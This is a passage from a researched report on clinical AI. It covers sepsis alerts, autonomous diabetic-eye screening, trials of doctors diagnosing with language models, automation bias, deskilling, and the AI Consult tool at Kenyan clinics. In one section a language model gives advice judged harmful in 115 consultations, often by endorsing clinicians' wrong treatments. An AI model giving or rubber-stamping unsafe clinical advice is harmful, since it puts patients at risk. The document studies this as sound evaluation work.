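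The strongest evidence on deaths comes from a much simpler alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that introduced the alert in random order on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23%). Wong and colleagues describe this three-sign score as less accurate than Epic's revised model, but there is better evidence that using it saves lives.

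## Eye screening for diabetes by computer, 2016 to 2026

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is easier to automate than sepsis detection because it starts from a photograph, and a positive result normally leads to one action, referral to an eye specialist. Sepsis programs have to work from records that differ between hospitals, and staff have to decide what each alert means.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. At first the vessels form tiny bulges, bleed or leak. In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow. Fluid can also build up in the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision, causing swelling called macular oedema. Treatment works best early, but patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so guidelines generally recommend an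 eye examination every year. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to the disease each year and that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended examinations.

### Google's image classifier

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, described a program that Google had trained to find retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 photographs, giving each photograph three to seven grades. During training, the program adjusted its 22 million weights to bring its output closer to those grades.

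The program looked for referable disease, meaning macular oedema or retinopathy that was moderate or worse. Guidelines call for closer follow-up than a yearly test at that stage. The team tested the program on two sets of photographs not used in its training and compared its answers with the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists.

| | EyePACS-1 (United States) | Messidor-2 (France) |
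|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,963 | 1,748 |
| Good enough to grade | 88.4% | 99.8% |
| Referable disease, among those | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| AUC | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, first cutoff | 90.3% and 98.1% | 87.0% and 98.5% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, second cutoff | 97.5% and 93.4% | 96.1% and 93.9% |

Based on the American figures, about 80% of the photographs flagged at the first cutoff would show referable disease, compared with 56% at the second. A screening programme would probably still prefer the second, because an unnecessary visit to a specialist does less harm than a missed case, which can lead to blindness.

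The accuracy figures exclude the photographs that the ophthalmologists considered too poor to grade, nearly 12% of the American set. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of how well software reads images, but a clinic still has to do something for those patients. Gulshan and colleagues called for research on whether the program was practical in clinics and improved care.

### The program in Thai clinics

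Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that the specialists' answers typically came back in one or two weeks. MIT Technology Review reported that the whole process took up to ten weeks, which is plausible because nurses often sent several weeks of normal-looking images at once.

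Human graders also made errors that the program could correct. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a test on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Google's program had a sensitivity of 97% for referable disease, compared with 74% for the human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with their 98%.

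Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use the program in 11 clinics over eight months. At its best, it gave a result within minutes. But it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, and Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share rejected. Google had trained the program on high-quality images and set it to reject poorer ones to avoid unreliable results. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting.

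At first, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph and thought the journey unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the program ran on remote computers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. but that staff had screened only ten in the first two hours.

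During the study, the team changed the rules so that specialists reviewed the rejected photographs and the patient's records before the patient had to travel, as Beede (2020) describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This spared some patients a needless journey, but specialists again had to read some of the photographs, which was work the program was supposed to reduce.

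Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported the program's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatened sight, its sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the specialists who also read the images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The program could therefore read photographs from working clinics at least as well as specialists. The problems Beede and colleagues saw were mostly in getting usable photographs to the program.

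A specialist checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test screening without specialists. Nor did it establish whether fewer patients lost their sight. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the study, pointed out that nobody had validated solutions to the slow connections, camera problems and lack of shared electronic records. Google says the program has since supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

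### A diagnosis without a specialist

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is autonomous, meaning a clinic acts on its result without a clinician reviewing it first. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa, developed it with his company, IDx, now Digital Diagnostics. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

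The operator takes two photographs of each eye. Within seconds, the software checks whether they are good enough and, if not, prompts the operator to retake them. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries again. Separate detectors then scan the photographs for signs such as tiny bulges, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings.

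IDx-DR gives one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. The "more than mild" category includes macular oedema. The company fixed the cutoff, so clinics do not have to choose one as hospitals do for Epic's sepsis score. A patient with a positive result needs to see an eye specialist, and one with a negative result should have another test in a year.

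In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites on 900 people with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated it after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients, and readers at a specialist centre graded them without seeing the software's results.

Among the 819 patients with complete results, IDx-DR identified 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy. The software produced a diagnosis for 96% of patients who had a reference grade, although nearly a quarter needed eye drops first.

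An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the novice operators, a less selective group of patients and a stricter comparison, since the expert photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected only 33% to 73% of cases, so a patient might not have been safer with an ordinary examination.

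IDx funded the trial, but an outside contractor kept the software locked and denied the company access to the results. Forty patients lacked a complete reference grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The test is also narrower than a full eye examination. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software, which was not designed to flag this sign, did not flag six of them. A patient with a negative result might assume that their eyes are entirely healthy.

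In ordinary remote screening, someone qualified has to read every photograph, so the number of readers limits how many patients a programme can screen. A family doctor's clinic can offer IDx-DR without such a reader, and a specialist sees only the patients with a positive result or unusable photographs. Patients get the result before they leave, so staff can explain it and arrange any referral. The maker has accepted contractual liability for the diagnosis, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

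### Whether more patients get examined and treated

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes in the ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. One group had the autonomous test during a diabetes clinic visit. The other received a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second.

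The 100% figure is unsurprising, since those patients were already in the clinic when staff offered the test. Being able to test patients during a visit is also the system's practical advantage, because most of the patients in the other group never made the extra trip, even after someone explained why they should.

Of the 25 patients with a positive result, 16 (64%) later saw an eye care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the other group, but the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the others had only a referral for a routine check.

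A retina specialist who reviewed the images estimated the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. This implies that about 10 of the 25 patients it flagged had retinopathy and 15 were false alarms. But none of the 18 patients examined in the other group had the disease, so the software probably found several cases that referral would have missed. The trial did not measure vision. Abràmoff was one of its authors, and the FDA had authorised the system only for people aged 22 or older.

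A trial in Rwanda tested more fairly whether an immediate result gets more patients to a specialist. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, software identified 275 patients who needed a referral. Researchers randomly assigned them to hear this at once or to wait until a person had graded their images. In the first group 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% in the second (p = 0.048). Immediate results helped, but almost half of the patients who received them still did not attend.

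*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that attendance was 24 percentage points higher with AI (confidence interval 13 to 35). The studies varied widely, and some compared AI with human grading and others with a routine referral. The Rwandan figure of 12 points is therefore a better guide to the effect of a faster result alone.

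Leong, Wolf and colleagues studied 3,745 adults referred to an eye institute from Johns Hopkins primary care clinics (*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, 2026). Patients referred by the software were more likely to attend than those referred by their doctor, and The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* reports that the difference was particularly clear among African-American patients. The study was not randomised, and the software referred only patients with a positive or unusable result, who again had more reason to attend.

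None of these studies shows that patients kept more of their sight. But good evidence shows that finding and treating retinopathy early prevents vision loss, so attendance is a useful process outcome.

### Uptake in the United States

American clinics have been able to bill for the autonomous test under code 92229 since January 2021. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of records from 62 health care organisations. Clinics used the code in 3,440 of 154,136 cases of diabetic eye imaging (2.2%). Use of the code hardly changed, from 58 times per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023.

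*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is more recent, although its data also end in 2023. It counted 14,133 uses of AI software among about 16 million privately insured adults over six years. Three quarters were for a heart scan, which leaves about 3,600 for everything else, including the retinal test. Both studies may miss clinics that use the software without billing for it, and uptake may have risen since 2023.

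The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but a clinic that has it may test few patients with it. The retinal test is still one of the more widely used kinds of medical AI. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* found that only software for retinopathy and for coronary artery disease had passed 10,000 insurance claims.

### Payment, cameras and referral capacity

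Cataract & Refractive Surgery Today's *AI Beyond the Clinic* (2026) credits the billing code with moving autonomous screening from pilot projects to "broad deployment". The rate stayed flat from 2021 to 2023, which does not support this claim, at least for those years. Its author also has ties to a company that makes such software.

Per-test payments cover a clinic's costs only if the clinic tests enough patients. At a hypothetical $40 per test, a clinic that tests ten patients a week for 50 weeks receives $20,000, which has to cover the camera, the software and staff time. Medicare added its payment for mammography software to a test that radiology practices already performed in large numbers, whereas eye screening is a new service for a family doctor.

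Clinics have another incentive to use the autonomous test. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a quality measure for American health plans counts it as a completed diabetic eye examination. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports savings of about 52% per diagnosed case, but these come mostly from lower costs to patients and their caregivers, which do not help a clinic pay for a camera.

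The original IDx-DR trial used a tabletop camera. Digital Diagnostics has since developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that needs only one photograph per eye, and *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of this version at eight primary care sites. The handheld camera captures less of the retina, with less contrast, which makes its images harder to read.

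Cameras are unlikely to be the only obstacle. Hutton reports that use of conventional remote imaging, which also needs a camera but relies on human readers, rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023. Some clinics evidently could take photographs but did not use the autonomous software. Hutton also lists cost, limited awareness, the difficulty of fitting the software into existing work and the need for FDA approval with particular cameras as obstacles. The billing data cannot show how much each one matters.

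Wider screening also creates work for eye specialists. In the primary care programme that Atta describes, 27.2% of patients needed a referral, as did 31.5% in the Thai study, including patients with unusable photographs or poor vision. Referring only these patients would save most of the appointments needed if everyone saw a specialist, but it could increase demand where few patients currently see one. In ACCESS, 31% of the patients who had the autonomous test needed a referral, while only 22% of the comparison group saw an eye care provider. An autonomous test can make up for a shortage of people to read the photographs, but someone still has to invite the patients, take the photographs and provide treatment.

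## Doctors with language models in controlled tests, 2023 to 2026

Language models spare doctors most of the data entry that INTERNIST-1 and DXplain required. Since 2023, researchers have compared these models with doctors and also tested them as an aid to doctors. The models have usually scored well alone, but doctors who used them have sometimes improved a great deal and sometimes hardly at all.

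### Microsoft's step-by-step test

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is software that guides an existing language model through a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the series that had supplied INTERNIST-1's test cases. Unlike INTERNIST-1, MAI-DxO started with only two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask for the rest.

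At each turn MAI-DxO could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and released only what MAI-DxO had specifically requested. If the published case did not include a test, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would have hinted that the test was not relevant to the diagnosis. A third model, the judge, compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment. When physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on only five.

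MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without this structure, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

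For comparison, 21 American and British doctors with a median of 12 years' experience worked through the 56 most recent cases with the same gatekeeper. On average they spent about 12 minutes on a case and were right 19.9% of the time, and the best of them reached 41%. MAI-DxO, running on o3 at its most accurate setting, was right in 85.5% of the full set of cases.

Most of that accuracy came from o3, which scored 78.6% with only simple instructions. The five-doctor structure mainly saved money. Its standard form raised accuracy to 81.9% and cut the average cost of a case from $7,850 to $4,735. A version with a budget scored 79.9% at $2,396 per case, less than the $2,963 the doctors spent.

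### Restrictions on the comparison doctors

Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online source because the cases and their answers are online. This also took away resources doctors rely on. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that such artificial conditions remove the complexity of real practice.

The version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026 partly answers this objection. Doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References thus closed 14 points of the 61-point gap. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026).

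The *Science* study also included more typical cases, taken from 325 emergency department records. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases and generalist doctors 46.8%. MAI-DxO's advantage was smaller than on the journal's cases but still large, so it was not limited to rare, puzzling cases.

Neither version included specialists. In the 2025 test, 17 of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. In practice they would have referred many of these patients. The 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 was a harder comparison because it included the expert discussants. The Microsoft results are strong evidence that the system outperforms a generalist working alone on such cases, but a hospital cannot tell from them whether it would outperform a team.

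### What a simulated case leaves out

The gatekeeper answered questions about symptoms accurately and in clinical language, but real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and mention the important symptom last. Someone also has to examine the patient, since an enlarged spleen appears in the case file only after a doctor has felt it or seen it on a scan.

Test results arrived immediately in the simulation, and the patient did not get worse while waiting. Nori and colleagues used cost to discourage needless tests, but a price does not capture the pain or danger of a biopsy. They also point out that none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. They therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none, which matters most in general practice.

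A separate study in *Science* used records from a real emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians using only the information available in the record at the time. At the first assessment, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for the better of the two physicians, a difference of about nine patients. These records were much messier than a journal article, so the result answers some doubts about tests on simulated cases. But the researchers tested the model by itself, and a hospital that gives it to doctors also needs to know what they will do with its answers.

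### Doctors with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known trial of whether language models help doctors diagnose, published as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomised 50 doctors (26 attending physicians and 24 residents) to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

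| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by two percentage points after adjustment, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The model also did not save a significant amount of time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives averages of 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without.

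The 1999 trial of QMR and Iliad also found only a small gain, but those programs were often wrong, whereas GPT-4 scored far higher than the doctors it was supposed to help.

The 92%, however, came from a secondary analysis, and GPT-4's 16-point lead over the doctors without it had a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. It was also a score for reasoning, not the share of diagnoses that were right. A language model readily writes out the evidence for and against every possibility, while a doctor with six cases and an hour may know the answer and write less, so the gap in diagnostic accuracy may have been smaller than the gap in scores.

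Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors had asked GPT-4 poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. All three explanations are plausible, but the trial tested none of them.

A related trial had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the model raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), and doctors who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case.

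The extra time may account for some of the gain, and the task may matter too. A treatment plan has many parts, so a doctor can add a suggestion from the model, such as a follow-up test, without giving up anything already in the plan. McDonald's reminders had the same advantage over diagnostic programs. The effect of the task is only a conjecture, since the two trials also used different cases and scoring.

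### The ALLIANCE trial

GPT-4 was a general-purpose model. In the ALLIANCE trial, posted in August 2026, Kremer and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system that has carried the European Union's CE mark for medical use since March 2025. The trial included 82 physicians from seven hospitals in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, according to RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

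The physicians diagnosed three written cases of uncommon rheumatic diseases, first unaided and then again with help. For the second diagnosis, half used Prof. Valmed, a retrieval-augmented language model. The researchers encouraged the others to use any resource except a language model, according to the trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*.

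| | Prof. Valmed | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First choice correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among three choices, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.99 for a correct first choice. The ten-point difference in the third row was not statistically significant either (p = 0.291).

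Doctors in the comparison group gained just as much from ordinary searching and a second look at the case as doctors using Prof. Valmed did. Without that group, the tool would have appeared to add 11 points.

ALLIANCE failed to improve accuracy because its tool, Prof. Valmed, was not accurate enough on the test cases, whereas doctors in Goh's trial failed to benefit from a much more accurate model. When the researchers ran Prof. Valmed without a doctor, its first choice was correct 33.3% of the time, the same as for the doctors who used it. With only three cases, though, a single disease that the tool handled badly would have lowered its score a lot, so 33.3% is a poor guide to its accuracy in rheumatology as a whole.

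Equal accuracy in less than half the time would be useful in a busy clinic, so Yesil Science is too harsh in interpreting the time saved as doctors reaching confident mistakes faster. Overconfidence is still a fair concern. Doctors with Prof. Valmed were 39% confident on average before using it and 57% afterwards, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. RheumNow reports the same pattern in the comparison group, so the tool was not the only cause of overconfidence, and searching by any method seems to make doctors surer of their answers.

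### Trials in which doctors improved

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial designed in response to Goh and colleagues' result. The researchers suspected that doctors had not known how to get good advice from a blank chat window, so they gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for collaborating with them. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences.

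Seventy clinicians took part. Those who received the model's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. Neither group that used the model scored significantly lower than the model alone.

Both trials used GPT-4, and the doctors who worked without a model scored nearly the same in each, 75% and 74%, so a better model or weaker doctors would not easily explain the different results. The new form of exchange is the most likely cause, because a doctor who sees a disagreement written out has to consider it. But the trial that used the summary had no group using GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, so it is not certain that the summary made the difference.

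Training is another possible remedy. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 60 doctors, who first took an AI course covering what language models can do and where they go wrong. The researchers then randomised them to work through up to six cases with or without a model. Doctors with the model averaged about 71% and those without it about 43%, a far larger gain than in any of the other trials.

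Both groups took the course, so the course alone cannot explain the difference between them. The trial shows that a language model helped trained doctors, but it did not test whether untrained doctors would have gained less. The doctors without the model also scored much lower than their counterparts in the American trial, which left more room to improve, and the model was newer. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give every doctor the model and train only half of them.

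Students also seem to benefit. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found an improvement in the same specialty as ALLIANCE, and several researchers worked on both trials. QMR and Iliad had likewise helped students more than experienced physicians. People who know less can gain more from the same advice, provided they can tell when it is wrong.

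These trials suggest that doctors improve when the model performs substantially better than they do and something makes them seriously consider its answer when it differs from theirs. In ALLIANCE the tool was no more accurate than doctors with a search engine. In Goh's trial the model performed much better than the doctors, but they were free to ignore it or ask it very little.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

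A doctor who consults a model can go wrong by rejecting correct advice or by accepting incorrect advice. An example with invented figures shows how the two errors combine. Suppose that in 100 cases the doctor alone is right in 60 and the model alone in 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right and the doctor wrong in 32 cases (80% of 40), and the doctor will be right and the model wrong in 12 (20% of 60). If the doctor accepts a share *a* of the good corrections and a share *b* of the bad ones, then:

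Correct diagnoses = 60 + 32*a* − 12*b*

| How the doctor responds to disagreement | *a* | *b* | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes the diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Changes half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Always accepts the model's answer | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Accepts most good advice and rejects most bad advice | 0.75 | 0.25 | 81 |

The doctor in the last row recognises good and bad advice three times out of four, and beats the model by only one case. A doctor with slightly worse judgement would get more cases right by always accepting the model's answer. Doctors may therefore improve with a model's help and still do worse than the model alone.

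This is a problem for the usual safeguard of having a doctor check the program's advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in *JAMA*, raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, because clinicians can be unreliable judges of when to trust a model. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both want AI to support doctors rather than replace their judgement. There are good reasons for that position, including that a doctor can examine the patient, knows the patient's wishes and can catch an error that no test case contained. But a hospital has to measure whether review makes a particular program safer.

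The calculation also assumes that the doctor's mistakes and the model's are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same unusual diseases, the model will correct fewer of the doctor's errors, and the doctor will be less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

Automation bias is the reason *b* may be high. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had been trained in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the advice was free of errors. For the others, the researchers had put deliberate mistakes into the advice on three of the six cases.

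Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly false advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained a mistake, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. The doctors did not have to read the advice and had learned that models make errors, so a warning and a course are evidently not enough to prevent automation bias.

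Every participant in the trial had a model, so there is no unaided score to compare with the 73.3%, and the trial does not show that doctors would have done better without one. The researchers also chose how often the advice was wrong and how convincing the mistakes were. A model that errs in one case out of 20 would mislead doctors much less often overall, although they might check it less carefully after a long run of correct answers.

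Training doctors to be more sceptical, so that they catch a model's mistakes, may also lead them to reject more of its good advice, and a design that presses them to follow the model will make them accept more of its mistakes. A common proposal is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, because this preserves an independent opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, however, doctors who did this scored no better than those who saw the model's opinion first.

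### Whether doctors lose skill

All these trials lasted hours at most, so they could not show whether doctors who rely on software every day become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software analysed the video and highlighted possible growths, and was not a language model.

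Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced the software in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

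| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without software, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without software, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With software, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in unassisted examinations fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had grown used to the software became less attentive without it. When the Leeds program was unavailable, results slipped back towards their old level, whereas in Poland they fell below it. A lower detection rate could harm patients, since those whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

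But the study was observational, and other things may have changed when the software was introduced. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it before its introduction. Such systems have generally helped doctors find growths in randomised trials, so this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were busier. Either could also explain part of the fall in detection in unassisted examinations.

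Three months is also very little time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, a habit that would be easier to reverse. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to randomise doctors to work with or without the software for a long period and then test all of them unaided. For language models, the same experiment would have to include trainees, who could come to depend on a model before learning to diagnose without one.

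## Language models in working clinics, 2025 and 2026

Two large studies have tested a language model in everyday care at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who trains for three years, completes a one-year internship, and can then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

### AI Consult

Penda added a language model to its electronic health record in February 2024. In this first version of AI Consult, a clinical officer clicked a button and chose a type of feedback to get written advice on the patient. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that officers used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. That is more than the 34% Kouri and colleagues found for decision support in general, but still less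 than half. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) put uptake at about 60% in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, and say the need to interrupt a visit to ask for feedback limited it. Some officers also lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not suit their clinic.

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of the consultations in which officers had asked for advice and found that the officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. The original notes raised a safety concern in 547 cases, and the advice helped remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them (22%).

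The panel also judged the advice harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of those (58%) the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. This may be too pessimistic, because when the researchers checked the most serious cases, they found that in most of them the model had failed to object to a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. Such a mistake would reach the final notes even if the officer ignored the model.

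Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 to run automatically. Each time an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to the next, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The result usually comes back within three seconds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks moderate ones that the officer can choose to read. For a serious concern, a red warning pops up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still reject the advice.

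Penda first tried checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also showed too many red warnings about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. The finished tool had all four features that Kawamoto and colleagues had linked to success in 2005.

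### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI studied the new version during nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 worked without it. The main analysis starts on 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

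The published reductions in errors imply approximately these rates:

| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

One fewer visit in every 18 had a diagnostic error, and one fewer in every 14 had a treatment error. These are large effects for decision support, but the physicians could judge only what was in the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't record the answers would have appeared to make a mistake. Better record-keeping may therefore explain some of the improvement, especially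 in history-taking, but it is less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions.

Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped to analyse the results and write the paper. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, the Kenyan surgeon Okumu (2026) warned against celebrating such results too early.

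### The effort to raise uptake

During the first month, clinicians with the tool often left its most serious warnings, the red ones, unresolved. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. The software also ran invisibly for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. Both groups started at 35% to 40%.

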